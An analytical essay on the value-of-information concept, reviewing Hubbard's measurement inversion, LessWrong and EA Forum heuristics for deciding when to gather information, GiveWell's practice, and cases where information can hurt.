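By 1999 Hubbard had analyzed about 20 large IT investments, each with 40 to 80 variables, and calculated the information value of every variable. Most variables had an information value of zero. Clients had usually never measured the valuable ones, such as the chance that the firm would cancel the project, and the variables they had spent the most time measuring usually had little or no information value. He found the same pattern in another 40 projects, in fields that included military logistics and venture capital, and named it the measurement inversion.

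It is less surprising than it sounds that most variables are worth nothing, as one of the book's own examples shows. A firm can lease a machine for $400,000 a year and expects it to save $600,000. The normal formula gives these values for learning one variable exactly while the others stay uncertain:

| Variable | 90% interval | EVPI |
|---|---|---|
| Units made in a year | 15,000 to 35,000 | $5,700 |
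| Maintenance saving per unit | $10 to $20 | $100 |
| Labor saving per unit | −$2 to $8 | $100 |
| Materials saving per unit | $3 to $9 | 5 cents |

The lease has a 14% chance of losing money, but almost no plausible figure for materials would make the firm reject it.

Measuring variables together can be worth much more than measuring them separately, even when each is worth little on its own. Learning both the maintenance and the labor savings is worth about $1,300, because the lease would be a mistake if both were low. If each costs $200 to measure and nobody can know the production level in advance, someone who followed AIE one variable at a time would stop measuring and act, and miss a $400 study worth $1,300.

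Hubbard's main illustration of the inversion is a British insurer that employed three or four people to count "function points", a measure of software complexity, to predict how much work each project would take. Over more than 300 projects, their estimates were on average no more accurate than the project managers' first guesses. This shows that the insurer's method was useless, but knowing how much work a project would take may still have been valuable.

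### Why firms might measure the wrong things

The economist Robin Hanson quoted these findings on his blog in *Missing Measurements* and doubted that simple misconceptions about measurement could explain them. He had tried to sell firms prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes and the prices serve as forecasts, and had met reluctance and even hostility when he proposed the most informative topics. Markets on project deadlines had been the most successful, but the firms that tried them usually shut them down. Hanson suggested that one reason, in this kind of case, is that managers want to be able to say after a project fails that nobody could have known.

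Hubbard's book similarly suggests that managers prefer measurements likely to bring good news. But in his replies on Hanson's blog, he put more weight on familiarity. He said firms measure what they know how to measure, remain uncertain about the rest, and assume the rest is too difficult to measure because they don't know what measuring it would be worth. In *Measuring everything that matters* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, he added that people who did worse on a few statistics questions in one of his surveys were also more resistant to quantitative methods.

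Hubbard told Hanson's readers that clients usually accept the need for a measurement once they see its value. *Decision-Analytic Approaches to Operational Decision Making* (2013), an analyst's account of earlier work at the computer company Sun, likewise reports that managers became keener to gather information when they saw its value in dollars. If fear of bad news were the main obstacle to measurement, a dollar figure should not remove it so easily. But Hubbard conceded that firms that hire him feel some commitment to following his recommendations, so they are a poor test of how firms in general would react.

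The pattern could also arise in a well-run firm. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that if measuring has diminishing returns, the variables a firm has studied most will be the ones it has least left to learn about. Hubbard agreed that long-measured variables are less uncertain, but replied that clients keep measuring them anyway. This is a good reply if he knows what they were about to measure next. He says he either asks them beforehand or looks at what they measured for earlier decisions, but the second method doesn't answer the objection.

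Another commenter suggested that firms pick variables for reasons unrelated to information value, such as how easy they are to measure. If three variables out of 60 are valuable and a firm measures five without regard to value, it will miss all three 77% of the time. Hubbard told Hanson that after more than 80 projects, the chance of the pattern being random error was "virtually zero". But firms that ignored information value would show the pattern in most projects, however many he examined. To establish a true inversion, he would need to show that clients measure valuable variables less often than random selection would.

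One of Hanson's readers observed that firms whose usual measurements work have no reason to hire Hubbard. Hubbard agreed that his clients are self-selected, but replied that a measurement inversion limited to complex, difficult decisions would be bad enough.

### The lack of an independent test

No independent study appears to have tested the measurement inversion, or whether AIE leads to better decisions than other methods. *Explaining 'How to Measure Anything'* (2014), which Hubbard wrote with the consultant Douglas Samuelson, cites more than 80 analyses, all by Hubbard's own firm. *How to Measure Anything in Project Management* (2025), by Hubbard, Budzier and Leed, extends the claim to "nearly every industry, profession, and type of decision" without new data on it.

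Hubbard has argued for a strict standard of evidence. In *Analysis Placebos* (2009), published by the operations research society INFORMS, he and Samuelson compare many decision methods to brandy, which makes a freezing climber feel warmer while the body loses heat faster. They want controlled comparisons of results over many decisions, and report that hardly any exist. The methods they consider proven include calibration training, breaking an estimate into parts, and Monte Carlo simulation, which calculates the outcomes of thousands of random scenarios. AIE uses all three, but they don't list VOI calculations. By this standard, his clients' willingness to accept the results is weak evidence that their decisions improved.

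Calibration training has better support. In Hubbard's data on more than 900 people, those who say they are 90% certain may be right less than 60% of the time before training. After about half a day of training, roughly 80% of people are almost perfectly calibrated. The data come from the firm that sells the training, though Hubbard built on other people's published research.

### Measuring one thing and believing it is another

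A LessWrong reader asked whether the book had a section on how to avoid thinking you are measuring X when you are measuring Z. Another shared the worry and gave the example of judging programmers by how many lines of code they write. Muehlhauser answered that the book has no such section but gives advice on this throughout, including an explanation of why p-values, the usual test of statistical significance, don't measure what readers may think. A third commenter found line counts useful on his own projects, where he had no incentive to inflate them, and recommended keeping the data used to run a business separate from the data used to reward people.

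That advice deals with cheating, but an indicator can also mislead when nobody cheats. A VOI calculation needs an assumption about how closely the indicator follows what matters. If that assumption is wrong, the calculation will assign a high value to a bad measurement. Hubbard's first step helps by making people say what they mean and why they care, but it doesn't guarantee that they will choose the right indicator.

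### Recommended and used

The book had sold 65,000 copies by 2014, so its success did not depend on LessWrong. The review has been cited for more than a decade on LessWrong and the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. GreaterWrong lists 39 links to it from posts and comments on the two sites. The earliest, from October 2013, include a meetup in Tempe, Arizona, called "How to Measure Anything I" and an effective altruism reading list. The latest is a comment from June 2025. The EA Forum's value-of-information page gives the review as one of only two further readings. Outside both communities, CIO Wiki's *Applied Information Economics (AIE)* repeats Muehlhauser's wording of the first step and the story that follows it.

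These are mostly signs that people recommend the book. The EA Forum page lists posts on VOI up to May 2026, including one from the charity evaluator GiveWell that March, but none of the titles mentions Hubbard or AIE. Examples of people using the method are much harder to find. After reading only the first step, one commenter on the review listed eight variables for tracking progress in learning mathematics, defining progress as a reduction in the expected work remaining. Others objected that useful work can reveal how much more there is to do. The commenter had not yet calculated the value of measuring progress this way.

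The clearest application by people other than Hubbard is in international development. IWMI, a water research institute, says researchers used AIE to analyze eight projects, including one to draw groundwater from the Merti aquifer in Kenya. The best practitioner's account on LessWrong is a 2023 link post, "We've Been Thinking About Measurement All Wrong". The post calls Hubbard's book one of the most important on decision-making, but reports that AIE usually has to be adapted and simplified a good deal before clients will accept it, even when they have read the book.

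## Value of information as a habit for stopping and acting, 2011 to 2026

People rarely have the figures that Hubbard's method needs for everyday decisions. On 22 November 2011, the same day as Vaniver's four examples, Kaj_Sotala posted "5-second level case study: Value of information", an attempt to turn VOI into a habit that needs no figures. The title refers to an idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, who held that to develop a rationality skill, people must learn to recognize a problem automatically and respond with a practiced procedure, all within about five seconds.

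### Sotala's six steps

Sotala wanted to catch himself when he acted at once despite high VOI or gathered more information despite low VOI. He worked mainly on the first error, which he thought was the worse problem for him. He thought telling himself to do a "conscious VoI evaluation" wouldn't help, because he was lazy and didn't know what it involved. So he looked for feelings that could act as triggers, and found hesitation before a big decision and a nagging feeling that something isn't quite right.

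He then imagined being about to reveal something embarrassing about himself in a public online conversation. It might bring relief or ridicule, and he wasn't confident which, so he would hold back and discreetly gauge people's reactions first. From this case he drew six steps:

1. Notice a moment of doubt or hesitation before doing something.
2. Picture the possible consequences.
3. Ask whether it would be a big deal if one of them happened and another didn't.
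4. If so, ask how surprising each major consequence would be.
5. If several would be unsurprising and it matters which one happens, ask whether more information would make at least one of them more surprising.
6. If it would, hold off and gather information. If not, act on the current best estimate, or flip a coin if the options are close.

Sotala admitted that this might take more than five seconds and that he hadn't been doing it consistently. He also recognized that a big decision that doesn't feel big would not trigger the first step.

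The procedure has other weaknesses. Step 5 checks whether information would change what a person expects, but VOI depends on whether it would change what they do. For example, a buyer who can have any crack in a bicycle mended cheaply might pass all the tests in steps 3 to 5 and pay for a worthless inspection. The steps also leave out the cost of the information and filter out unlikely outcomes, even though Sotala rightly notes earlier in the post that a 1% chance of changing his mind can matter when a million euros are at stake. If switching would gain the full million, that chance is worth €10,000.

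### When to stop, and when to flip a coin

Vaniver's post included advice on when to stop researching. Someone researching careers can keep an upper and a lower bound on each estimate and watch how far the last few findings moved those bounds. If the bounds barely moved, further research probably won't change much. The aim is to choose when to stop rather than stop when tired.

This works if the next finding will resemble the last few. A tenth salary survey may change nothing because the reader has learned all they can from surveys, while a day spent with someone in the job could still change the decision. The gummed coin also shows that a worthless observation can come before a valuable one, since its second flip is worth nothing and its third is worth 40 cents.

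Vaniver also gave a shortcut for deciding whether to seek information. If its cost is known, one can stop calculating its value as soon as the possible results considered so far justify that cost. With the original bicycle, a 20% chance of avoiding a $200 loss is worth $40, enough to justify a $25 inspection that is certain to find any crack.

Vaniver's post also describes flipping a coin when a decision is hard as common advice in decision analysis. The reasoning is that a hard decision usually means the options are about equally valuable, so choosing the wrong one loses little value. This is true if their real values are close, but a decision can also be hard because the estimates are close and very uncertain, which is when VOI is highest.

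Suppose two job offers look equally good. If the difference in their value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $500, choosing by coin flip loses about $200 on average compared with knowing which job is better. If the standard deviation is $50,000, the average loss is about $20,000, and a few weeks of inquiries could easily be worthwhile. Sotala's order of steps avoids flipping the coin too early, because it puts the check for useful information first.

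David Manheim, who wrote a dissertation on VOI, later suggested that anyone uncertain enough to flip a coin should take the riskier option. He gave no reason, but the advice makes sense when the choice can be reversed, because a person can leave a risky job that turns out badly and keep one that turns out well. The riskier option loses this advantage if the choice is permanent. In a 2011 comment about slot machines, Vaniver had similarly said that a rule favoring machines whose payout rate might be very high has the value of exploring built into it.

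### Asking what the answer is for

The highest-scoring post under LessWrong's VOI tag never uses the term. In *Privileging the Question*, posted in April 2013, Qiaochu_Yuan argues that people tend to answer whatever question they are given. The media choose questions that attract viewers, and academics may choose those that interest their advisers or are easy to publish on. Someone can reason carefully about gun control without asking whether another question deserves their attention more. Yuan suggests asking, "What do I plan on doing with an answer to this question?" and considers "nothing" a bad sign.

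This covers the effect on a decision, which Sotala's fifth step leaves out. Yuan goes further, because a question with some value can still be a poor use of time if a better one is available.

One commenter objected that academic research depends on people pursuing questions whose uses nobody can foresee. Yuan replied that this was why the examples were political, and offered to add an exemption for intellectual curiosity, which now appears in the post. Another reader asked why political questions should not get the same exemption. It is hard to see a principled reason, and an exemption for anything interesting would cover most idle questions. A reader of *LW4EA Privileging the Question*, a repost on the EA Forum, found it overwhelming to vet every demand on their attention but still thought the counter-question very useful.

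The best time to ask whether information would change a decision is before getting it. *Decision Making* (2005), a blog post aimed at executives and venture capitalists, summarizes research by the psychologists Anthony Bastardi and Eldar Shafir. They found that people often delay a decision to get information that would not have affected their choice, and then let it affect their choice. Someone who asks afterwards whether the information mattered may therefore wrongly conclude that it did. Writing down in advance what one would do after each possible answer is a simple safeguard.

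### A dispute about stopping too early

*Crush Your Uncertainty* argues for investigating even after a VOI calculation favors stopping. Its writer, whom a commenter calls Nyan, was developing zinc-air fuel cells and gave three reasons. People's confidence fluctuates, so they may stop when they happen to feel sure. They also round off what they know, so that "95% X, 5% Y" becomes "X" in memory, and one time in 20 this causes trouble later. Finally, reasoning with a lot of uncertainty is slow because each possibility has to be worked through separately; nobody could design a computer chip, for example, without treating its transistors as reliable.

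Readers complained about the lack of examples, so Nyan gave two in the comments. In the first, a fuel cell was losing voltage, and the only serious hypothesis was corrosion at a contact. The team could have soldered the contact straight away, but they first measured the resistance between all the points. This confirmed the corrosion and also showed why the cell was leaking and how the leaks spread, although it didn't change the repair. In the second, two groups disagreed about whether a delivery of zinc had been 3 kg or 7 kg. They agreed on the next delivery and dropped the matter, but the later measurement seems to have been the wrong one, and by then the chief executive was looking for someone to blame.

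A commenter replied that if a test is worth doing, a VOI calculation that rejects it must be wrong. Nyan answered that the criticism applied to the "straightforward" calculation, which looks at one decision and misses benefits that add up across many. Both are right. Suppose an assumption has a 5% chance of being false, and relying on it if it is false costs $100 each time. Checking it is worth at most $5 for one decision but up to $100 for 20, if nobody would otherwise notice the error. A $30 test could therefore be worth paying for across the 20 decisions, but not for one alone.

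Nyan conceded that fast engineering work may differ from most of life. Another commenter thought that for most uncertain matters, more data isn't worth gathering. The two examples can't settle this, because Nyan chose them to show the benefits of thoroughness.

The exchange is also the clearest sign that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) taught VOI, since Nyan described the straightforward calculation as the kind someone would learn by following CFAR's advice. The remark doesn't show how much time CFAR spent on VOI or whether its students used it.

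### Manheim's five questions

Manheim's dissertation had used elaborate statistical models to calculate VOI. In a 2019 post on the EA Forum, he advised readers never to use such models, or even to read a dissertation about them, because simple questions get almost all of the benefit. His procedure starts with five seconds of thought about whether more information would help. Anything cheap and easy to find out, one finds out at once. If the decision is still open, one spends five minutes by the clock on these questions:

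1. What decision are you making?
2. What important things do you not know?
3. Would knowing them change your decision?
4. How could you become less uncertain?
5. Is that information worth what it costs?

Unlike Sotala's steps, these cover both the effect on the decision and the cost. The time limit also answers the objection that calculating VOI may itself be a poor use of time.

Readers found the fifth question hard. One said that VOI sounds great in theory but soon becomes a "hopeless pedantic muddle". Manheim said that his dissertation had partly reached the same conclusion. As a rough guide, he suggested that if a good career is worth a couple of million dollars more than a bad one, it can make sense to spend up to 5% of that difference on the decision. For someone who is really uncertain, he said, even a year or two of exploring can make sense.

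He gave the example of a person who thinks there is a 50% chance they would enjoy working in finance. A summer internship would settle the question, but a 15-minute conversation with someone in the field might move the chance to 90% or 10%. If enjoying finance would be worth G more than the alternative, and disliking it G less, the internship is worth 0.5G and the conversation 0.4G, or 80% as much in a tiny fraction of the time. After an encouraging conversation, the internship is worth only 0.1G more. It is optimistic to expect one conversation to be that informative, but it is sensible to try the quicker source first and then reconsider the slower one.

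A reader pointed to an online VOI calculator. Manheim agreed that the basic calculation is easy once everything is quantified, but said that people rarely quantify all the relevant variables or properly explore their options. These steps matter more than the calculation, because a missing option can change the VOI greatly.

### Wentworth's games of Civilization

Knowing about VOI may not be enough to act on it. John Wentworth reached this view in *Lessons on Value of Information From Civ* (October 2020), after playing a version of the strategy game Civilization that shuffles and mostly hides the tree of technologies players unlock. In this version, certain actions reveal where a particular technology is.

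Wentworth describes a technology tree with several branches and one important technology at the end of one of them. He estimates that a player searching blindly unlocks about half of the tree to reach it, while a player who knows the right branch unlocks about a quarter. After his first game he deliberately watched for high VOI, but still regularly noticed that he wasn't investing enough in information. The game showed him three technologies available to research, and it felt natural to pick the best one. He had to stop and think to see that all three hardly mattered compared with finding Shipbuilding. Sotala's triggers would not have helped, because picking the best visible option involves no hesitation.

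Wentworth thinks the problem is much worse outside the game, where there may be hundreds or thousands of paths and information might cut the effort of searching by a factor of 50 or 500. Those factors are about right for finding one valuable path among 100 or 1,000 that look equally promising, if a clue reveals exactly where it is and takes almost no effort to get, but real clues are seldom that good. A commenter pointed out that the game gives players a perfect map to fill in, while people making real decisions have to draw the map themselves.

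### Uses in 2024 to 2026

Mr. Keating's *Evaluating the ROI of Information* (March 2025) turns the habit into a review of what one has already read or heard. Keating sorts information into trivia, meant only as entertainment; material that feels like learning but changes nothing; and "effective information", which has a measurable impact. Conversations with Keating's father about running were effective, while the running books he recommended were not. For personal finance, the books were effective and the conversations were not.

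Such a review can show which sources tend to be useful, but it is a poor test of any single inquiry. Four out of five inspections of the used bicycle would find no crack and leave the buyer's plan unchanged, yet each is worth $40 before the result is known.

gwern, whose 2012 calculations had drawn so many corrections, now relies on them less. In *Self-experiment risk-taking interview* (2026), he tells the interviewer, Elizabeth van Nostrand, that he sometimes calculates VOI when designing an experiment, but that such calculations are "always so incomplete". He uses them to raise hard questions, such as how useful a result would really be to him, and then lets his gut decide, usually over months.

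He had mostly stopped experimenting on himself because he no longer trusted his measurements. On his best days he might finish one important project while skipping the gym and going to bed late, so most of his measures would record a bad day. A reader of the Hubbard review had asked about this problem of measuring one thing while believing it is another.

The charity evaluator GiveWell still calculates VOI, on a much larger scale. GiveWell's *How Do You Value Information?* (2024) introduces the idea with a couple who take a trip together before committing to each other. A 10% chance of discovering that they are incompatible can justify an inconvenient trip, and a camping tour may teach them more than a beach resort. According to GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 26* (2026), it made 18 grants in 2025, worth about $39 million, to improve later funding decisions. One paid for a survey of how much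 iron-fortified flour households in six Indian cities were eating, and the results informed a decision to renew a program's funding.

*Valuing Information as a Philanthropic Funder* (Brown, Salisbury and Ball, 2025) describes VOI as one input into GiveWell's decisions about funding new trials. It gives examples of trials that affected tens or hundreds of millions of dollars in later grants. This is GiveWell's account of its own work, and a trial can affect a grant without improving it. Still, an organization that directs such sums can justify calculations that would waste the time of someone choosing a melatonin supplement.

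### The tag page

The definition of VOI on LessWrong's tag page comes almost word for word from the first sentence of Vaniver's post. LessWrong users Ruby and brook edited the page in August 2020, and the only change since then was by an internal site account in February 2025. In January 2022 an EA Forum editor called the LessWrong page "just a stub" and removed a link to it from the Forum's VOI page.

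In May 2026 the tag listed 27 posts:

| Year of post | Posts | Median points | Highest points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2013 | 9 | 84 | 230 |
| 2014–2020 | 3 | 31 | 54 |
| 2021–2024 | 9 | 6 | 52 |
| 2025 | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| January–May 2026 | 0 | – | – |

All four tagged posts above 100 points date from 2010 to 2013. Interest in posts with this label has clearly fallen, but the count is much weaker evidence of how often people use the idea. Two people, MondSemmel and Yoav Ravid, made six of the 16 additions recorded in LessWrong's history of the tag. The list omits *Crush Your Uncertainty* but includes a proposal for preserving human knowledge. Manheim's five questions appeared on another site, and someone who has learned to ask what an answer is for has no particular reason to write a post about it.

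### Information with no decision in view

Johannes C. Mayer stated a common objection in the title of a July 2022 post, "Gathering Information you won't use directly is often useful". Tomasik (2017) argues in *Learning "Useless Information" Is Not Useless* that all learning is somewhat useful, partly as intellectual exercise. *Exercises in Comprehensive Information Gathering*, a LessWrong post, recommends brief surveys of many fields, because a first physics class teaches much more than an eighth. Wentworth likewise advised a reader of his Civilization post against looking for facts that directly affect one's plans. He argued that people often need to understand a system broadly before they can tell which parts matter to them.

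gwern's experience supports the objection. In 2012 he expected to keep reddening his screen at night almost whatever his experiment showed, so he gave it little or no VOI. In the 2026 interview he says the result convinced him to replace his living-room lights with bulbs that redden on a schedule, a decision he had not included in the calculation. Manheim had told readers that two chapters of his dissertation were irrelevant unless they were designing something like a system for detecting disease outbreaks. Two years later he wrote that such systems had turned out to matter more than he had implied.

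In principle, VOI includes these benefits, since it can cover any number of future decisions. A commenter under *Privileging the Question* imagined research that raises the chance of solving each of 2,000 problems by 0.1%, which would solve two more problems on average. But nobody can list all their future decisions, and a reader who had tried to build VOI models for several decisions at once reported that the models soon become intractable. Allowing for unknown benefits also makes it easy to justify almost any reading. A sensible compromise is to set aside limited time for broad learning and keep the strict test for inquiries that delay a decision.

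### When information does harm

Information can also leave a person worse off if other people react to their having it, or even looking for it. Sotala's imagined speaker faces this risk, because asking around about an embarrassing subject may give the secret away, and ignoring the answers would not undo that.

Good's proof that free information never hurts on average assumes that the chance of seeing each result doesn't depend on how the person would respond to it. Diffractor's 2018 post "VOI is Only Nonnegative When Information is Uncorrelated With Future Action" uses a standard puzzle called Parfit's hitchhiker to show that the proof can fail without that assumption. In the puzzle, a traveler is stranded in the desert, and a driver who can predict the traveler's behavior will offer a lift only to someone who will pay $1,000 on reaching town.

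Suppose rescue is worth $1 million to the traveler. A traveler who is bound to pay regardless of what they see gets the lift and ends up with $999,000. One who looks first and then does what is best will see, on reaching town, that the rescue is over and paying gains nothing. The driver predicts this and leaves them in the desert. Choosing after looking is at least as good in any situation the traveler might be in, but it prevents them from being rescued.

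The harm comes from being unable to stick to a plan. A traveler who can commit to paying loses nothing by looking, because "pay anyway" is an available plan. Inspecting a bicycle frame does not cause this problem, because what the buyer will do about a crack does not affect whether the frame is cracked. The problem arises mainly when dealing with people who can predict one's choices, as in negotiations and threats.

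### Whether the habit improves decisions

No study appears to have tested whether people who learn the VOI habit make better decisions. CFAR acknowledged in *New applied rationality workshops (April, May, and July)* that its material had not yet been through rigorous long-term studies, though it said that former participants tended to report getting a lot of value from the workshops. Bastardi and Shafir's research suggests that there is a real error to correct, but they did not test a way to correct it. Wentworth's report is discouraging, since he knew the concept well, was trying to apply it and still fell short by his own judgment. He is only one player, but a game like his would suit a proper trial in which researchers taught the habit to a random half of the players and compared how much each group spent on information and how often its members won.
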